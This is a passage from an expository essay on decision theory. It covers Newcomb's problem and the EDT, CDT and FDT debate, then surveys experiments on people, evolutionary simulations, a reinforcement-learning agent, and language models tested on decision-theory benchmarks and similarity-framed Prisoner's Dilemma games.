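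Kment changes the decision rule. The agent holds fixed all facts that her decision does not causally affect, and assesses each act on the assumption that it is compatible with them. If she is certain that those facts determine her act, she in effect follows EDT. If she is certain that they do not, she in effect follows CDT, and if she is unsure, she takes a weighted average of the two. In Ahmed's bet she keeps her arm down, because raising it is compatible only with a past in which she loses. If she is certain of determinism, she also takes one box in Newcomb's problem, though she doesn't think she causes the prediction.

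### What the bets imply for copies

At most, these bets support the claim that either the laws or the past would have been different if the agent had acted differently. This is weaker than the claim that her choice settles what her copies do. On Dorr's view, the past would usually have differed only in microscopic ways, and the predictor would have made the same forecast and put the same sum in the box, so Dorr still defends taking both boxes.

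Dorr's view does not settle whether, in Carlsmith's whiteboard case, the other copy's board would have been different if one copy had written something else. A tiny difference in the past might have made the first copy's computer malfunction, and the other copy would still have written what it actually wrote. But if one holds fixed that both computers worked properly, the difference must go back to before the copying, and both boards would have been different. Dorr allows context to influence which facts one holds fixed, so his view may allow either answer.

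Kment's rule does recommend that a program cooperate if it is certain its act is determined. But under the same rule, a smoker who is certain of determinism should follow EDT and quit, unless the tickle defence works. The rule therefore treats a shared gene and a shared computation alike, whereas FDT gives different advice in the two cases.

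## Tests from 1992 to 2026 on people, simulated populations and language models

Since 1992, researchers have told people and programs that they face a predictor, or someone who reasons as they do, and recorded their choices. These tests can show how the subjects reason and how much they earn as a result. The tests are less useful for showing which reasoning is right, because one-boxers and two-boxers already agree about who ends up with more money.

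### People who do not know what the other player did

In 1992 the psychologists Eldar Shafir and Amos Tversky published an experiment in which 80 undergraduates played a series of games on a computer, each against a different unseen person. Some were Prisoner's Dilemmas, and the same dilemma could come up with or without information about the other player's choice. Participants cooperated 3% of the time when they knew that the other player had defected, 16% when they knew that the other player had cooperated, and 37% when they did not know.

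CDT cannot explain the rise in cooperation, because defecting pays more whichever choice the other player made. EDT can, because a participant's own choice is evidence of what a similar player chose until she learns what that player did. But Shafir and Tversky doubted that the participants believed they had any influence. They proposed the term *quasi-magical thinking* for acting as if one's choice could affect an outcome without really believing that it can.

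They also gave 40 participants a version of Newcomb's problem. One box held 20 points, and the other held 250 points if a computer program had predicted from the participant's earlier choices that she would take only that box. Participants learned that 92% of earlier one-boxers had found the 250 points, against 17% of two-boxers. Under EDT, one-boxing was therefore worth 230 points and two-boxing 62.5. About 65% took one box.

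Uncertainty can also change people's choices when those choices are not correlated with the unknown outcome. In another study from 1992, Tversky and Shafir asked students to imagine an attractive holiday offer just after a hard exam. More than half would buy the holiday if they had passed, and more than half if they had failed, but only about a third would buy it before knowing the result. Buying a holiday is no evidence about an exam result, so these students were not following EDT. They seem not to have worked through the two possibilities. Neal cites Shafir and Tversky for this effect, and hopes that describing exactly how a predictor works will make people less inclined to take one box only because they are uncertain.

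The cooperation in the Prisoner's Dilemma could therefore come from evidential reasoning or from a failure to reason case by case. To tell which, an experimenter would have to vary how alike the players are, since only evidential reasoners should change their choices in response.

Professional philosophers favour taking both boxes, unlike Shafir and Tversky's students. In the PhilPapers Survey that David Bourget and David Chalmers ran in 2020, 39% accepted or leaned towards taking both boxes and 31% towards taking one. In their 2009 survey the figures were 31% and 21%. Two-boxing's lead hardly changed between the surveys, while the share of respondents who held a view grew. No money was at stake, so the philosophers were reporting what they think one should do, which may differ from what they would do.

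### Theories competing under evolution

Agents in a computer simulation can follow a decision theory exactly. In *Functional Decision Theory in an Evolutionary Environment*, Topper (2020) has agents that follow FDT compete directly with agents that follow other theories. Topper thinks people should adopt whichever theory maximises utility most effectively, and that this matters more than which theory makes the most metaphysical sense. This applies the argument from wealth to an evolving population instead of to individual people choosing between the boxes.

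Topper takes EDT to recommend against smoking in the smoking lesion case. That follows only if the tickle defence fails, so anyone who programs an EDT agent this way has settled a disputed question against EDT before the competition begins.

The programmer of any such model must also decide what the agents know about each other, and this choice can determine which theory wins. Suppose agents meet at random and play a Prisoner's Dilemma in which each player gets 2 if both cooperate and 1 if both defect, while a lone defector gets 3 and the other player gets 0. A share f of the agents follows FDT and the rest follow CDT.

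If agents can recognise each other's decision theory, followers of functional decision theory (FDT) cooperate with each other and defect against everyone else. With payoffs of 2 for mutual cooperation and 1 for mutual defection, and a share f of the population following FDT, they average 2f + (1 − f) = 1 + f. Followers of causal decision theory (CDT) average 1, so FDT spreads from any starting share.

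If agents cannot recognise each other and a fraction f of them follow FDT, an FDT agent expects 2f from cooperating and 1 from defecting, so she cooperates when f is above one half. CDT agents then exploit her by defecting and average 3f + (1 − f) = 1 + 2f, always more than her 2f. CDT spreads until f falls to one half, after which everybody defects.

Both versions use the same theories and payoffs. A simulation can show which theory would spread under given conditions, which would interest someone designing agents for those conditions, but it can't show that a follower of CDT in either version made a mistake in her own game.

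### A learning agent with nothing to learn

Aryal, Banerjee and colleagues (2026), in *Infra-Bayesian Reinforcement Learning Agents Outperform Classical RL For Worst-Case Robustness*, tested an artificial agent on Newcomb's problem. Reinforcement learning trains agents by rewarding them for their acts, and it usually assumes that the environment responds to those acts and not to the agent's policy. Aryal and colleagues cite a 2021 result by James Bell and others that when this assumption fails, the common kind of agent, which learns a value for each act, can settle only on *ratifiable* policies. An agent has no reason to abandon a ratifiable policy while it expects to follow it. One-boxing is not ratifiable in Newcomb's problem, because an agent that expects to one-box would gain by taking the other box too.

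Infra-Bayesianism is a theory for agents that cannot put a probability on every hypothesis. The agent keeps a set of hypotheses and picks the policy whose expected reward is highest under the worst of them. When an observation rules out some course of events, the agent adds what its policy would have earned there to a running total. This makes its later judgements agree with those it made before the observation, which is also the aim of updateless choice.

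In the experiment, the transparent box held $1 and the opaque box $10 or nothing. The predictor read the agent's policy, including any randomising. If the agent one-boxed with probability p and the predictor's accuracy was α, the probability of a one-boxing forecast was

p × (2α − 1) + (1 − α)

so the agent's expected reward was

10 × [p × (2α − 1) + (1 − α)] + (1 − p)

This rises with p when α is above 0.55, the same threshold as under EDT when the large prize is ten times the small one. At an accuracy of 90%, always one-boxing is worth $9 and always two-boxing is worth $2. In results averaged over 1,000 episodes at each accuracy, the simulated agent chose the best policy every time, one-boxing above the threshold and two-boxing below it.

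But Aryal and colleagues gave the agent the whole table of rewards, the predictor's accuracy and the fact that the forecast depends on its policy. With nothing left to learn, planning for the worst case is the same as maximising expected reward. The experiment confirms that the program scores policies correctly when told how they influence the forecast. Aryal and colleagues grant that a follower of EDT would also one-box, but say that their agent does so for the correct reason. The agent's rewards are no evidence for this philosophical claim.

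### Questionnaires for language models

Large language models are more natural test subjects than people, because several instances of the same model often run at once. In 2024, Caspar Oesterheld and co-authors published a benchmark of questions about Newcomb-like problems. According to Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI progress, it now has 537 handwritten multiple-choice questions. Of these, 407 have objectively correct answers and test *capability*, such as whether a model can work out what EDT recommends. The other 130 test *attitudes*, such as whether the model itself recommends taking one box.

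The 2024 study found that models that scored higher on capability were more likely to one-box. *Every major LLM is a 1-box smoking thirder*, a post on LessWrong, describes this result and reports a retest of models current in early 2026, which added the smoking lesion and Sleeping Beauty. The models took one box, smoked, and gave heads a credence of one third. FDT recommends one-boxing and smoking, but a follower of EDT who accepts the tickle defence would do the same.

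Anthropic ran the evaluation on its model Claude Opus 4.7 and reported in the model's system card (a document published with each release) that more capable models had attitudes more favourable to EDT. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, released in June, again included a decision theory evaluation. Its *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5, released in July, listed no such evaluation among its contents.

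The trend does not show that capable models favour EDT over FDT. In *Opus 4.7 Part 1*, a commentary on the first of these cards, someone who worked on the dataset comments that EDT and FDT almost always agree on its questions, so the trend is about equally compatible with a growing preference for either. The dataset has few problems like the smoking lesion, and is not based on the assumption that EDT recommends against smoking. Opus 4.7 said no when asked outright whether it endorses EDT.

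A commenter on the dataset team reviewed the 17 questions on which Opus 4.7 did not fully side with EDT, leaving out some that also test other things. On 13 of them, EDT and FDT give the same answer, so the model departed from both. One of those 13 resembles a smoking lesion problem in which both theories recommend smoking (given the tickle defence), and the model chose the equivalent of not smoking.

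The questions left out show how hard attitudes are to measure. In one, an AI assistant notices that a program its user is writing will learn to behave more in line with CDT than with EDT, and the model has to say whether the assistant must warn the user. Opus 4.7 said "no" in all four runs. The dataset scores this as the CDT answer, but a convinced follower of EDT might also say "no" if they thought the matter too small to mention.

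Models pick up attitudes from training, so when they one-box, it may not be only because they understand the problem better. *Kimi likes causal decision theory more after RL*, another LessWrong post, covers Kimi K2.6 before and after reinforcement learning in games resembling the twin Prisoner's Dilemma. After the training, 24 of its answers to the 130 attitude questions had moved from agreeing only with EDT to agreeing only with CDT, and 2 had moved the other way. The same post reports that Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol each gave FDT as their preferred theory in all 100 runs. Philosophers are divided on the question, and the models' unanimity may partly reflect how much of the writing on FDT comes from its supporters.

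### A stated similarity from 0% to 100%

A model's stated choice may differ from the one it makes in a game. In *Do LLMs Take Care of Their Own?*, Kundu, Tewolde and colleagues (2026) had nine models play a single round of the Prisoner's Dilemma with the payoffs 3, 2, 1 and 0 used above. They told each model that the other agent's decision-making was X% similar to its own, and explained that X measured how similarly the two reason and reach conclusions when facing the same strategic problem. They also said that each agent was independently trying to maximise its own points and that the other agent had the same information. X ran from 0 to 100 in steps of ten, and each model chose ten times at each value.

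| Model | Cooperation as the stated similarity rises |
|---|---|
| DeepSeek V4 Pro, Kimi K2.6, Gemma 4 31B | From never to always, with a sharp switch |
| Gemini 3 Flash, Grok 4.20 | From never to always, over several levels |
| Qwen 3.5 27B | From never to always |
| GPT 5.4 mini | Never |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | Reaches 70% at a similarity of 80%, then falls back to 0% |
| GPT-4o | Mixed at every level, rising slowly |

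The six models that went from never cooperating to always cooperating reached full cooperation at a stated similarity between 60% and 80%. When the instructions did not mention similarity, every model except GPT-4o defected almost every time, as Emanuel Tewolde and others had also found in *CoopEval*, an earlier 2026 benchmark of ways to get models to cooperate.

Claude's peak rate of 70% is uncertain because it was measured on only ten choices, which gives a standard error of about 15 percentage points. The fall from 70% to zero is still too large to be due to chance.

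These models respond to likeness, as evidential reasoners should, whereas people who merely fail to think case by case would not. But Gemini, Grok and Qwen also cooperated when they had no information about likeness and were told only that a similarity score existed but was unavailable.

### An equilibrium for players who are partly alike

Kundu and colleagues propose a rule that describes much of this behaviour. In a *Nash equilibrium*, the standard solution in game theory, no player can gain by changing her strategy while the others keep theirs. In a *similarity equilibrium*, a player who considers a change assumes that each other player will make the same change with probability b, and otherwise stay put. For two players who both use strategy s, the condition is that for every alternative s′

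u(s, s) ≥ b × u(s′, s′) + (1 − b) × u(s′, s)

where u gives the player's payoff from her own strategy and the other's, in that order.

If b is 0, this is the condition for a Nash equilibrium in which everyone plays the same strategy, so both players defect. If b is 1, everyone changes together, and the players must use whichever common strategy is best for all of them, as Hofstadter's superrational players would.

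The Prisoner's Dilemma with these payoffs has a tipping point at b = ½, where b is the probability a player gives to the other player making the same change she does. If both are defecting, each gets 1. A player who switches to cooperating gets 2 if the other also switches and 0 if not, so she expects 2b and switches if b is above ½. If both are cooperating, each gets 2. A player who switches to defecting expects b × 1 + (1 − b) × 3 = 3 − 2b, which is more than 2 only if b is below ½.

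Raising the reward for mutual cooperation to 5 and that for lone defection to 6 moves the tipping point to 20%. Raising them to 10 and 11 moves it to 10%. The models' behavior shifted accordingly, with Gemini, DeepSeek and Gemma cooperating almost always once the stated similarity reached somewhere between 10% and 30%. Multiplying all the payoffs by the same number doesn't move the tipping point, and it made no real difference to the models' choices. Gemini's switch to cooperation also became sharper with more reasoning effort, as the rule implies it should.

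The rule fits less well when there are three players. In a public goods game, each player may give up 1 point, which the experimenters multiply by 1.5 and divide equally, so every contribution returns half a point to each player. Contributing is worthwhile if 0.5 + 2b × 0.5 is more than 1, so the tipping point is again one half. But of the five models tested, only Gemini contributed at high rates when similarity was 60% or more. DeepSeek and Gemma never contributed more than 42% of the time, and Claude and GPT did not contribute. Kundu and colleagues suggest that the models may contribute less because, at a similarity of 50%, the chance that *both* others contribute is only 25%. That should not matter here, since each contribution returns half a point to each player whether or not the third player also contributes.

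Some games have no similarity equilibrium for certain values of b between 0 and 1. Kundu and colleagues offer the rule as a description of behaviour and do not claim it is rational. They note that following it requires some sympathy for EDT, because a follower of CDT who regards the similarity as mere correlation will defect whatever the value of b.

### The reasons the models gave

Kundu and colleagues also used another language model to search the models' written reasoning for 17 kinds of justification. Maximising one's own payoff was important in all the texts, while concern for the players' combined payoff was mostly absent. Superrational reasoning became more common as the stated similarity rose, and appeared in up to 96% of the texts. The models do not seem to have cooperated out of kindness, though their written justifications may not be what produced their choices.

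GPT 5.4 mini defended defection even at a similarity of 100%. It reasoned that defecting is better whatever the other player does, so a player who reasons the same way will also defect. Hofstadter had conceded that players who reason alike might both defect. Claude gave the same argument in one sample at 100%, but at 80% some of its samples compared expected payoffs instead. This difference may explain why its cooperation fell sharply when similarity reached 100%.

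Models that treated the score as the chance of a match differed in what they assumed the other player does when there is no match. Most assumed that the other player defects. Cooperating is then worth 2s at a similarity of s and defecting is worth 1, so the cutoff is 50%. A few assumed that the other player does the opposite, which makes defecting worth s + 3 × (1 − s) = 3 − 2s and raises the cutoff to 75%. This second assumption showed in Chicken, a game in which two drivers speed towards each other and each would rather the other swerved. At a stated similarity of 0%, Gemma drove straight every time, which is safe if the other driver is sure to do the opposite but reckless if the other driver decides independently.

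An earlier version of the instructions said only that the two agents were X% similar. The models understood this in at least three ways, so Kundu and colleagues rewrote the instructions until one reading predominated. Even so, some results depended on whether the agents were called, say, 80% similar or 20% different, which doesn't change the right choice under any decision theory. When the instructions gave the same scores as percentages of difference, Claude stopped cooperating altogether, and Gemma cooperated only at a difference of 0%.

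In 2026, Johannes Za and others studied a simpler case in which they told models whether the other player would reach the same conclusion. According to Kundu and colleagues, the models' cooperation depended on whether they expected the other player to share their reasoning, not on whether it was the same model. FDT makes the same distinction between running the same procedure and merely having the same origin.

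### Scores with something behind them

So far the similarity scores had been made up. Kundu and colleagues next told five models which test a score came from. Two of the tests were random coin tosses or die rolls assigned to each agent, so matching results were no evidence about how anyone would play. Gemini and Claude still cooperated when the score was high. DeepSeek and Gemma mostly treated the scores as noise but sometimes cooperated at a score of 100%. This weakens the case that the models were using evidential reasoning, since a careful follower of EDT would ignore such a score. Kundu and colleagues compare the result to an experiment in which people were more helpful to strangers who shared their birthday.

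They then computed real scores from the models' answers to 150 questions on each of four benchmarks. One method was to count how often two models gave the same answer. Another was to show each model the other's answers and reasoning and ask it to judge how similar they were. On Humanity's Last Exam, a test of expert knowledge, the models often gave different answers but still judged themselves to be very similar. When they played each other, they earned an average of 1.02 points using scores from the first method and 1.62 using scores from the second. With the first method, scores from tests of moral judgement and personality led to averages of about 1.7.

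These averages only measure how often the models cooperated, so they do not show that the cooperators benefited. With these payoffs, each player who switches from defecting to cooperating adds 1 point to the pair's total, so the average payoff is 1 plus the share of choices that were cooperative. An average of 1.7 means that 70% of choices were cooperative. A model that cooperated with GPT 5.4 mini because of a high score got 0 points if GPT defected, as it usually did.

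In another 2026 study, Alexander Meulemans and others let models infer similarity from their past games with each other or from how each had played against the same third parties. This gives a model better evidence about the other player than a single number does, but it also lets the model predict the other player in ordinary ways. Kundu and colleagues used only one number to rule this out.

The cleanest test would use exact copies. Two runs of the same model with the same instructions come close, but language models usually choose their words partly at random, so the runs can act differently even though they share a policy. If two runs of Claude each cooperated with an independent probability of 70%, they would match only 58% of the time. An experimenter can remove the randomness so that the two runs always match. Each run will then get 2 points if they cooperate and 1 point if they defect.

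Every theory in the debate predicts those scores. The disagreement over whether either cooperator could have gotten 3 points by defecting alone would remain.
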